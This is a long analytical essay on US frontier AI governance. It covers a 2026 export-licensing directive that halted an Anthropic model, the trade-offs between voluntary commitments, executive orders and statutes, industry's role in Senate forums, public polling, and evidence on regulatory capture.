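From 12 to 30 June Anthropic was under a licensing rule, because the letter said it needed a licence before any foreign person could use the models. OpenAI's case is less clear. It agreed to a request, and no known rule penalised refusal, but the request was hard to turn down because the government had just disabled a competitor's best models.

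Conner calls the directive a stark contradiction of the June order, which disclaimed any licensing requirement. Legally, the contradiction is less stark than he suggests. The disclaimer means only that one section of the order does not authorise licensing, another section preserves departments' existing statutory powers, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate law. Politically, he has a point, because a developer who read the order on 2 June would not have expected to need a licence ten days later.

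It is harder to tell whether the system has lasted. The evidence consists mainly of two cases in one month and a framework that the administration reportedly completed in early August but did not publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release it. In October Conner still could not say which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. While the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot know whether officials are approving every major release or almost none.

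If this is licensing, it lacks most of what advocates of licensing wanted in 2023. Developers face the delay and uncertainty of a licence but have no published standard to meet. Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards and still lost its product three days after launch. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy", made without clear rules through interventions in particular companies. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, with which it had been fighting over military uses of Claude.

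That suspicion is unproven. Amazon's report gave officials a reason to act, and Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic, which has a product to defend, claims that weaker models could do as much. But the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge between that claim and Amazon's report. Secrecy also makes abuse easier to hide. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party.

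### Promise, order and statute

The measures since 2023 allow a comparison of the instruments in practice.

| | Enforceability | Durability | Public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary commitment** (2023 promises, 2026 Accord) | No direct penalty, though a false public claim may count as deception | Lasts as long as the company chooses | Depends on what the company publishes |
| **Executive order** (14110, 14409) | Only through powers that a statute already gives | Any president can revoke it, as Trump did after less than 15 months | The text is public, but reports and tests may be secret |
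| **Directive under an existing statute** (June 2026 letter) | Immediate, with civil and criminal penalties | Until officials withdraw it, in this case after 18 days | The letter is private unless somebody releases it |
| **New statute on frontier AI** | Penalties and inspectors, if Congress provides them | Until it expires, Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down | Public debate and text, with further disclosure if Congress requires it |

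Voluntary testing of frontier models continued after Trump ended the compulsory reports. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a federal institute access to major new models before and after release, and in June 2026 Anthropic could still point to nearly two years of such testing. The arrangement probably lasted because it was useful to both sides and demanded little of the companies, so it might not survive a test result that threatened a valuable launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the results public.

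The letter to Anthropic was the most forceful measure of the period, and it was issued under a statute. But Congress had written that statute for exports, so it had no test for when a model is too dangerous and no duty to explain the decision to the public. A law for frontier AI would need both to be fairer than the directive.

Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the most sensitive tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

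Anthropic asked for much the same on the night it switched off its models, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In 2023 developers had argued for a law mainly to restrain themselves and their competitors. After June 2026 they also had a selfish reason to want one, because a statute can limit what officials may do to a company.

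## Whether companies should lead the policy conversation

A company that wants a law to limit officials' power over it will also want a say in writing that law. Developers already had a large say in 2023. Whether they should have led the debate depends on which of at least four roles "leading" describes.

A company can supply facts, as Anthropic did when it told senators about its biological tests. It can propose rules, as Altman did. It can draft the rules, including the definitions and exceptions that determine who has to comply. It can also influence which questions legislators consider, which political scientists call agenda-setting. A company would be doing this if it steered Congress into spending a year on licences for future models and never addressing training data.

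Outsiders can check some of these roles more easily than others. Another laboratory can repeat a test, and critics can argue against a public proposal. Draft text is harder to check because an exemption for one company may be a single clause in a long bill. Agenda-setting is the hardest to check because nobody records which questions a committee left out.

### The argument from expertise

The case for company leadership starts from the claim that developers know most about their models. In 2023 they clearly knew most about how their models were built, but partly because they kept information secret that they could have chosen to share. A hospital or bank knows more than a developer does about what happens when its staff start relying on a model.

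As supporters also point out, developers often see the dangers first. But managers at OpenAI missed early signs of the Hugging Face break-in, and it was Amazon's researchers who found the way around Fable's safeguards.

Governments also lack technical staff, as Congress did in 2023, but that is at least as good a reason to hire experts as to defer to companies. Legislators who can get free advice from industry feel less need to pay for their own, so the shortage may persist.

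Finally, rules written without developers may not work, because outsiders can overlook problems like those Anthropic found only when it applied its own safety policy.

This is largely true, and it is a strong reason to ask companies for facts and for their objections to a draft law. But it justifies letting them choose the law's aims only if one also assumes that the people who know most will fully report what they know and want roughly what the public wants.

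### The argument from legitimacy

Critics doubt that assumption because companies have a stake in the result. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, observed that executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Meta's Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after releasing Llama 2. According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Russell noticed at a Senate forum in December 2023 that the people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

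This can happen without anyone lying. People who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it, and investing gives them a further reason to think so. A financial interest does not always lead people to play down the risks, since the heads of three leading developers had signed the extinction statement. But legislators have little evidence for judging whether an executive is sincere. Marcus believed Altman's support for regulation when they testified together, but later wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that he probably shouldn't have believed him.

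A company can also mislead by disclosing selectively. It might run twenty safety tests and publish only the fifteen reassuring results, all of them accurate. Economists who study disclosure argue that silence can reveal bad results. This works only if legislators know that a test took place and can verify the score. Suppose they know that every developer has scored its model's danger from 0 to 10. If they assume that a silent developer has an average score of 5, every developer below 5 gains by publishing. Silence then suggests a score of about 7.5, so developers with a 6 or a 7 publish too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent. In 2023, however, no federal law required a test, so a silent company might not have run one.

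Companies may narrow the agenda before they speak to a legislator. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These workers had little authority over products and made progress mainly by presenting a concern as a matter of regulatory compliance or product quality. Concerns that fitted neither description tended to go unaddressed. The interviews covered product decisions, not lobbying, but a company that has no internal process for a problem is unlikely to bring it to Congress.

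Even an honest executive would have no mandate to settle questions of value. A developer might estimate how much an early release would raise the risk of catastrophe and how many medical discoveries it would bring forward. Deciding how much risk to accept for those benefits is a value judgment, and the people exposed to the risk did not elect the developer. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, told Miller that he would find the risk unacceptable whether the odds were those of a coin flip or Russian roulette. A more precise estimate would not settle his disagreement with someone willing to take that risk.

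The objection that companies have no mandate to decide policy applies to anyone outside government, including professors and campaigners. It does not count against companies that only give evidence. Senator Cruz took that view in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), saying that senators should hear from everybody involved and "make up their own minds". He is right in principle, but senators who cannot evaluate the advice may end up following it.

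### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company should clearly help set the policy agenda, because legislators will not know about the danger until it tells them. But it has a reason to play the result down if it wants to sell the model, and perhaps to exaggerate it if a strict law would hurt its rivals more. Legislators can take the warning seriously and have government scientists repeat the test to check it. The company should explain what it found and how, and public officials should decide what response the finding justifies.

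The expertise argument is weaker when a senator asks a chief executive who should run the regulator, as Kennedy did with Altman. Altman probably knew better than most senators which people understood the technology, so his suggestions would have been useful. But a list of names is harder to check than a test result, because a senator cannot tell whom Altman left out. An official who owes the job to OpenAI might also hesitate to refuse it a licence. Congress could ask rivals and critics for names too, publish all the suggestions, and apply conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. OpenAI would otherwise be helping to choose its own supervisor, but there is little harm in hearing from Altman if Congress takes those precautions.

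### Schumer's closed forums

The Senate's largest effort to learn about AI in 2023 took place mostly in private. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough, so he hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat.

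The first forum had 22 guests, including Altman, Zuckerberg, Musk, Krishna and Bill Gates, as well as labour and civil rights leaders. According to Miller, around 60 percent of the guests came from high-profile technology companies. More than 60 senators came, but they could not ask questions, and Schumer excluded the press and the public. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023).

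Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts told the Washington Examiner that billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could "do that out in public". She pointed out that a hearing lets senators ask tough questions, sometimes of witnesses under oath. Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Others objected to the guest list. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told Bloomberg Government that there was scepticism about whose views the forum represented.

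According to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation*, Schumer replied that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation and that a technical subject required experts. Rounds said the guests competed with one another and disagreed. Young challenged the critics to name somebody who was missing. Bernie Sanders, a critic of large corporations, saw nothing wrong with a dialogue. Blumenthal held his own hearings in public but had also met privately with Microsoft's Smith before Smith testified. He said he would learn from any source willing to help.

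That people can be more candid in private is a weak reason to close a meeting where guests gave three-minute statements in front of most of the Senate. Secrecy also meant that Jalonick and O'Brien had to rely on an anonymous attendee to learn that Krishna had opposed licensing there, whereas IBM's testimony in May is on the public record. Schumer himself said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Senators learned little from this, since the guests disagreed about what the role should be.

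Later forums were smaller and had more varied guests. At the fourth, Narayanan said that some AI products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anybody. Vendors are unlikely to volunteer this. Still, only 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from labour unions. Two of the 21 guests at the ninth, on national security, represented civil society groups and one represented a union. By Miller's account, technology companies there asked for more government money for military AI, and participants spent little time discussing whether to increase that spending or what dangers it posed. The companies thus helped set the agenda, as did Schumer, who opened the session by stressing competition with China.

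The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation and called for few explicit guardrails. They asked committees to consider new liability standards, to work out when export controls should apply to powerful models, and to study how likely human-level AI was. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists the roadmap's support for a federal privacy law and more money for testing, but does not list a licensing agency.

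Krishna praised the roadmap, while Tech Policy Press found civil society's reactions almost uniformly negative. Kak and West of AI Now called the roadmap's proposals "no substitute for enforceable law". On 20 May, the privacy group EPIC and 52 other organisations and advocates published a "shadow report" (EPIC, 2024). They warned about any process "that begins with industry in the driver's seat" (Axios, 2024).

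The roadmap did not simply follow the companies' wishes, partly because those wishes conflicted. Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for licensing, Krishna opposed it, and the roadmap left it out. Young had joined the effort largely to keep Congress from acting too broadly, so politics may explain the omission just as well as lobbying does. Schumer heard the $32 billion figure from a guest at the first forum, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had already proposed it, so it may not reflect the companies' influence. The forums are better evidence that executives had unusual access than that they controlled the outcome.

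### What the public thought

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates regulation, published a poll a month before the first forum. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent did not. The institute's announcement does not give the exact question on trust, and it gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as both 83 and 86 percent.

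Two larger surveys from 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, give more detail.

| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AIPI, July 2023** | 1,001 voters | Trust in technology executives to regulate AI | 82% do not trust them |
| **Pew Research Center, February 2026** | 5,119 adults | Confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 59% have little or none |
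| **Pew Research Center, February 2026** | The same | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or none |
| **Verasight, June 2026** | 1,690 adults | Purpose of the rules AI companies have proposed | 43% mainly to benefit the companies, 9% mainly to protect the public, 15% both equally, 33% unsure |
| **Verasight, June 2026** | The same | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety | 49% government, 16% companies, 35% unsure |

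People distrust companies, but by Pew's figures they have even less faith in the government's ability to regulate them. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43 percent chose the companies, 28 percent the government and 26 percent an independent body. This is compatible with the other answers, because people can expect companies to make AI safe and still want someone else to test it. Verasight also found 89 percent support for independent review of the most powerful systems before release. None of these pollsters asked who should lead the debate over new laws, so the polls show suspicion of companies' motives more clearly than opposition to hearing from them.

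### Who brings evidence to regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies give regulators the most evidence, as one might expect if they know most about AI. The team collected written comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Removing form letters and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664 comments. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, finding 81 to 90 percent of those the team had marked by hand in a sample. The team then compared types of commenter, allowing for comment length and for differences between organisations and between agencies' requests.

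In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical material, and found little sign of it in the comments alone. They also found that more than half of commenters cited their own work at least once, and that businesses did not do so more than others. But 38 organisations, about 5 percent of the total, made 55 percent of all the self-citations. Thirteen of these were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade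 associations.

The title refers to a distinction between an honest broker, who widens the choices open to a policymaker, and an issue advocate, who argues for one of them. Tran and colleagues place civil society groups in the first category and businesses in the second. Their data do not fully support this, because a campaigner can cite fifty sources that all favor the same position. Counting citations also misses evidence that only developers can provide, such as a company's description of an unpublished test of its own model. The team also did not measure whether comments persuaded any agency. Still, their results undermine the idea that regulators would be short of evidence without industry, at least where the evidence is public.

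### Other sources of expertise

Independent scientists can supply much of that public evidence, and several did in 2023. Russell and Bengio both testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee and attended Schumer's eighth forum. They knew the field as well as company scientists did, but they could not inspect an unreleased model without its developer's permission. Academics also lack the computing power to reproduce frontier work. The 2024 roadmap endorsed a bill to establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for researchers. Because frontier hardware is so expensive, the facility is more likely to help scientists study existing models than train competing ones.

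Government can employ its own experts. Schumer's group asked for money for NIST's testing work and for the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up within NIST. It also asked for money to clear years of overdue maintenance on NIST's buildings, a sign of how far the agency was from matching a frontier developer. Government testers in the United States and Britain have since examined models before release. They have no product to sell, but they have relied on voluntary agreements for access, and a new administration can change their priorities.

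Companies could also let outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

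This is a large improvement on 2023, when Anthropic found that outside auditors depended heavily on the developer's staff. People who work inside a company for months can find out which tests it ran and did not publish, which makes selective disclosure harder. But a redaction could remove the detail a legislator needs, and a delayed report might arrive after a vote. The comparison with banks is also too favorable, because bank examiners have a legal right of access, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

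## Regulatory capture and the evidence for it

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation meant to protect the public is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry or another special interest. Even a bank examiner with the power to enter a bank uninvited can end up serving the bank. Critics alleged regulatory capture in 2023 as soon as AI developers began asking for licensing requirements.

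### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971. He wrote, in a passage Dickinson quotes, that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought a politically strong industry would ask the state for subsidies, fixed prices, control over who may enter the market, and restrictions on substitutes. In his example, butter producers would want the state to suppress margarine.

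Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of research on regulatory capture gives a narrow and a broad definition. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agency meant to control them. The broad sense covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, including taxes and legislation. The narrow definition does not fit 2023, when there was no AI agency to manipulate. The broad one is too loose to support an accusation, because it includes ordinary lobbying.

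*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in policy against the public interest.

| | The policy serves the public | The policy harms the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry influence produced it** | Useful participation | Capture |
| **Industry influence did not produce it** | Ordinary good policy | Ordinary policy failure |

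Lobbying therefore may or may not lead to capture. A developer that explains to officials how a safety test works is supplying expertise, even if it hopes to benefit. If a company and an independent scientist both want audits, a law requiring audits may reflect honest agreement. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a rule matching what one group wanted does not by itself prove capture.

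Both conditions are hard to establish. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals, from preventing harm to legal certainty. Someone who cares most about innovation may therefore see capture in a licensing law that someone who cares most about safety considers a success. Establishing the second condition requires knowing what the law would have contained if the companies had not been involved.

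### How it happens

Companies have an advantage over the public even when nobody behaves badly. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings five companies $20 million each. Each company will hire a lobbyist to gain $20 million, but no customer will hire one to save $1. Dickinson expects this imbalance to make technology law favour established firms.

Developers can use the advantage by controlling information, since they decide what to publish. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when disclosing more was normal in the industry. A company can also send an agency more technical material than the agency's staff can read.

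Capture can also happen more slowly, as regulators come to share the industry's outlook. Ball stresses that capture need not be corrupt and often develops through routine contact between regulators and the firms they regulate, especially in technical fields where officials find it hard not to defer. Prestige adds to the firms' influence. An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

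People also move between government and industry. An aide who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and a former aide knows whom to contact in government. Schumer's former top aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at his first Insight Forum. This is evidence of access, but not of any effect on policy. Companies can also pay for technical posts inside government. The people in these posts bring knowledge that Congress lacks, but their salaries depend on industry.

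Agenda-setting may be the most effective route, because it works before anyone has drafted a rule. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better statistics than their critics. A company can also publish its own safety policy and let it become the model for legislation, though Wei and colleagues add that such policies can do good.

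People who support a rule can be sincere even when it leads to regulatory capture. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with a story about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists made the moral argument for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, profited because their legal competitors had to close. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen had already cast AI executives as the bootleggers, who he said wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software.

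The bootleggers-and-Baptists story explains how a coalition forms, but not whether the rule it supports is bad. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers support it. The story also applies to opponents of regulation. People who sincerely believe in open research argued against licences alongside investors such as Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in companies that would have needed licences or competed with companies that had them.

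### The cost of compliance

The claim that regulation shuts out small firms depends on fixed costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. That would be 50 percent of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, but 0.05 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. If the large company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would recover the cost with $25 million in additional sales, or 0.25 percent of its revenue. It could therefore make more money under the law if the law drove away a few competitors.

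A revenue threshold can remove the burden from the start-up. If the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing until it has grown 50-fold, and compliance then takes 1 percent of its revenue. If the threshold is $20 million, compliance takes 25 percent of its revenue when the exemption ends, and the founders may prefer to stay small or sell to a larger firm. An exemption therefore protects competition only if it lasts until a growing firm can afford to comply.

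Compute thresholds don't depend on a developer's revenue, and Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million now, compliance costs $5 million, and computing gets 30 percent cheaper each year. After five years the same run costs about $17 million, and compliance has risen from 5 percent of the training cost to about 30 percent. Legislators can raise the threshold to exempt these firms, but better algorithms make dangerous models possible with less compute, so a higher threshold may miss more of them.

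Some costs fall mainly on large companies. A two-month licensing delay for a product that would bring in $100 million a month would cost its owner $200 million in sales, 40 times the compliance bill. A start-up with little to sell would lose much less. An established developer would have to weigh this risk against whatever it gained from having fewer rivals.

The arithmetic also leaves out the main complaint of open-source developers, that they cannot monitor a model once they have published its weights. Meta could easily pay $5 million, but the money would not give it that ability. An exemption for small firms would therefore not solve the problem, which is closer to Stigler's example of butter producers seeking to suppress margarine than to a start-up's compliance bill.

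### The accusations of 2023

At the Senate's May hearing, Welch asked about the dangers of regulating badly. Marcus warned of a kind of greenwashing, in which Congress appears to act but only burdens small companies so heavily that they can't compete with large ones. Hawley said that agencies are usually captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and gave this as a reason to let people sue instead. Even so, Marcus wanted a cabinet-level agency, and four months later Hawley endorsed a framework that included a licensing body.

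In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI and were spreading fear of human extinction to get laws that would damage it. At about the same time Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on social media of attempting regulatory capture.

Hassabis publicly disagreed with LeCun. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat to humanity, which did not fit a theory that big companies had invented the threat. Hinton's reply is a good answer to the claim that the fear was manufactured, but it does not address the weaker claim that companies used a fear others sincerely held. Yandle's theory requires only the weaker claim. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the Bletchley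 summit, objected that not every safety rule is capture and that challengers to the leading companies were also asking for government intervention.

Some companies had an interest in making accusations of regulatory capture. Meta was giving away models that a strict licensing law might have kept closed. Wei and colleagues question whether some of the accusations were sincere, citing LeCun and Andreessen among others. But an accuser with an interest in the outcome can still be right, and the test for both sides is what the proposed rule would do and whom it would affect. Altman had told senators that he wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, but his plan would still have covered a powerful open model like the ones Meta hoped to build.

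In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined the question in an inquiry into large language models, to which Andreessen's firm submitted evidence. In its February 2024 report, the committee warned that officials' reliance on a small circle of industry experts risked unintentional regulatory capture and groupthink. It did not conclude that ministers had been captured. It asked them to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to have outsiders challenge their plans before finalising them.

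### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues carried out the most direct study of industry influence in this period. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. They spoke with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and, in the remaining interviews, people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

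| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 |
| **Advocacy, including private meetings** | 13 |
| **Influence through academia** | 10 |
| **Withholding or selecting information** | 9 |
| **Social or technical status** | 7 |
| **Influence through the media** | 7 |
| **Donations and gifts** | 4 |
| **Flooding officials with information** | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this concern applied. One said AI companies had not yet made enough commercial progress to seek such protection, a reason that weakened as their sales grew. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when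 a training run costs a billion dollars. Using the invented figure above, compliance would add only 0.5 percent to the cost of such a run.

Interviews are a sensible method here, since much lobbying is private. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that count does not show that it caused any laws or is the strongest influence in Washington. The sample was not random, and showing people a list of channels probably prompted some of the answers. The team did not interview anyone at the companies, so it had to infer their motives. Interviewees also could not know what a senator would have done without a given meeting. The results are good evidence of what informed observers feared in early 2024, but much weaker evidence of what industry achieved.

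In a later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 at random from a collection their own experts had made and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

These numbers are less conclusive than they look. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, so the result depends heavily on who picks the articles. Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion. Two of the most common mechanisms were ignoring existing laws and misinterpreting them. A company that trains on copyrighted books without permission may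 be breaking the law, but Wei and colleagues would not call this capture because it does not change a policy. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs, and their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

### Capture that weakens the rules

Public debate in 2023 was mostly about rules that would be too strict for small firms. The danger of too little regulation is at least as serious, because a company can gain from having no rule, from a rule with a convenient exemption, or from one that nobody enforces. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a pattern of this kind in the United States, where the government built voluntary testing around industry expertise while much of the industry fought even a narrow state law.

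Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how safety work can serve this purpose. Publishing tests, releasing a model openly and reporting progress in making models behave as intended may each be worth doing, but each also presents the company as the technical authority and voluntary standards as the natural next step. They quote Amodei's 2024 letter to California's governor about a pending safety bill, in which he wrote that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also cite Google's comments on the draft EU AI Act, which favoured privacy-protecting techniques and noted that these would make it harder to give regulators access to datasets.

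Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques protect no one, and their examples do not prove bad faith. Testing was immature in 2023, and Amodei told the Senate so that year as a reason to fund better measurement. He asked for compulsory tests in the same testimony. But immature testing is a risky reason for legislators to wait, because developers do much of the research on testing and so have a large say in when it counts as mature. A company that benefits from delay could keep finding that the science is not ready.

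Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture, and that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. This case for caution concerns the likely effects of captured rules and is not evidence that anyone has captured them.

Ball opposes a central regulator, but he writes that over the past few decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to seek rules that would keep competitors out. He adds in a footnote that large firms have instead exploited existing rules, citing Amazon's careful path around antitrust law. This is one scholar's reading of the history, without a count of lobbying positions to support it, and OpenAI's and Microsoft's calls for licensing look like exceptions. But Google and IBM opposed licensing, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also saw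 little sign that companies wanted such rules. Congress never passed the kind of licensing law that the 2023 accusers feared. Industry pressure might itself explain the lack of a law, though that is just as hard to prove.

Ball is more worried about other special interests. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to apply pressure. He mentions a possible rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Such a rule could protect patients or only professionals' incomes, and officials would have trouble telling which, as they do with developers.

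### Safeguards and how well they work

The easiest remedy is for governments to publish officials' meetings with companies, gifts, donations and conflicts of interest. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought this would not be enough. One expected the disclosure of meetings to help only slightly, while another cited the strictly enforced American laws on registering lobbyists and foreign agents as proof that disclosure can work. Critics can use a published list of meetings to see where to look, but the list does not give them an equal chance to be heard.

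Public consultation is meant to guard against regulatory capture. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it has to invite comments and consider them. Tran and colleagues summarise the research on whether this helps, and the results are mixed. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did have it. A study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. The agencies may have cited those comments to protect themselves against lawsuits. Consultation also begins after the agenda is set, when officials have already chosen the question and written a draft. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend giving civil society groups access earlier.

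Limits on moving between government and industry have a clearer drawback. A long ban on joining a developer after leaving office would weaken officials' incentive to please future employers, but it would also discourage engineers from working for the government. Higher public salaries and independent funding for university research would reduce dependence on industry without excluding anyone. Several interviewees doubted that a targeted remedy could work when officials share the industry's outlook, since ethics rules cannot stop them from admiring its executives.

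Tobacco control offers a stricter model. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which have called for binding rules on contact between government and companies. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty already obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. However, a regulator of frontier AI needs to know what is happening inside the laboratories, whereas a health ministry can write a good smoking ban without a cigarette company's help. A more practical rule for AI would require that such contact be recorded and that officials check what companies tell them.

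Competition between regulators might also help limit capture. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could more easily supervise five or ten licensed private regulators than a thousand AI companies, and could compare what they report. They accept that the private regulators might collude with their clients and that supervising them would need robust funding. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in such markets, argues that many regulators with overlapping duties would probably be harder to capture than one. But the study does not model capture or claim to solve it, and it warns that the rewards for being first to market could outweigh anything a government offers. It recommends that researchers design formal tests for collusion.

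## What developers did when real bills arrived

A company can agree with a senator at a hearing without committing to anything. A bill with duties, deadlines and fines is a better test of why developers asked for regulation, and they faced several between 2023 and 2026. Four common explanations for their requests each imply a different response to such bills.

| Explanation | How the company should treat a real bill |
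|---|---|
| **Sincere concern** | Back binding rules on its own models, even costly ones, and object mainly to clauses that would not reduce the danger |
| **A barrier against rivals** | Back rules with high fixed costs, and oppose exemptions for small firms and open models |
| **One mild national rule** | Oppose strict bills and state bills, and support a light federal law that overrides them |
| **Public relations** | Praise regulation in general, resist specific texts, and welcome a law once it has passed |

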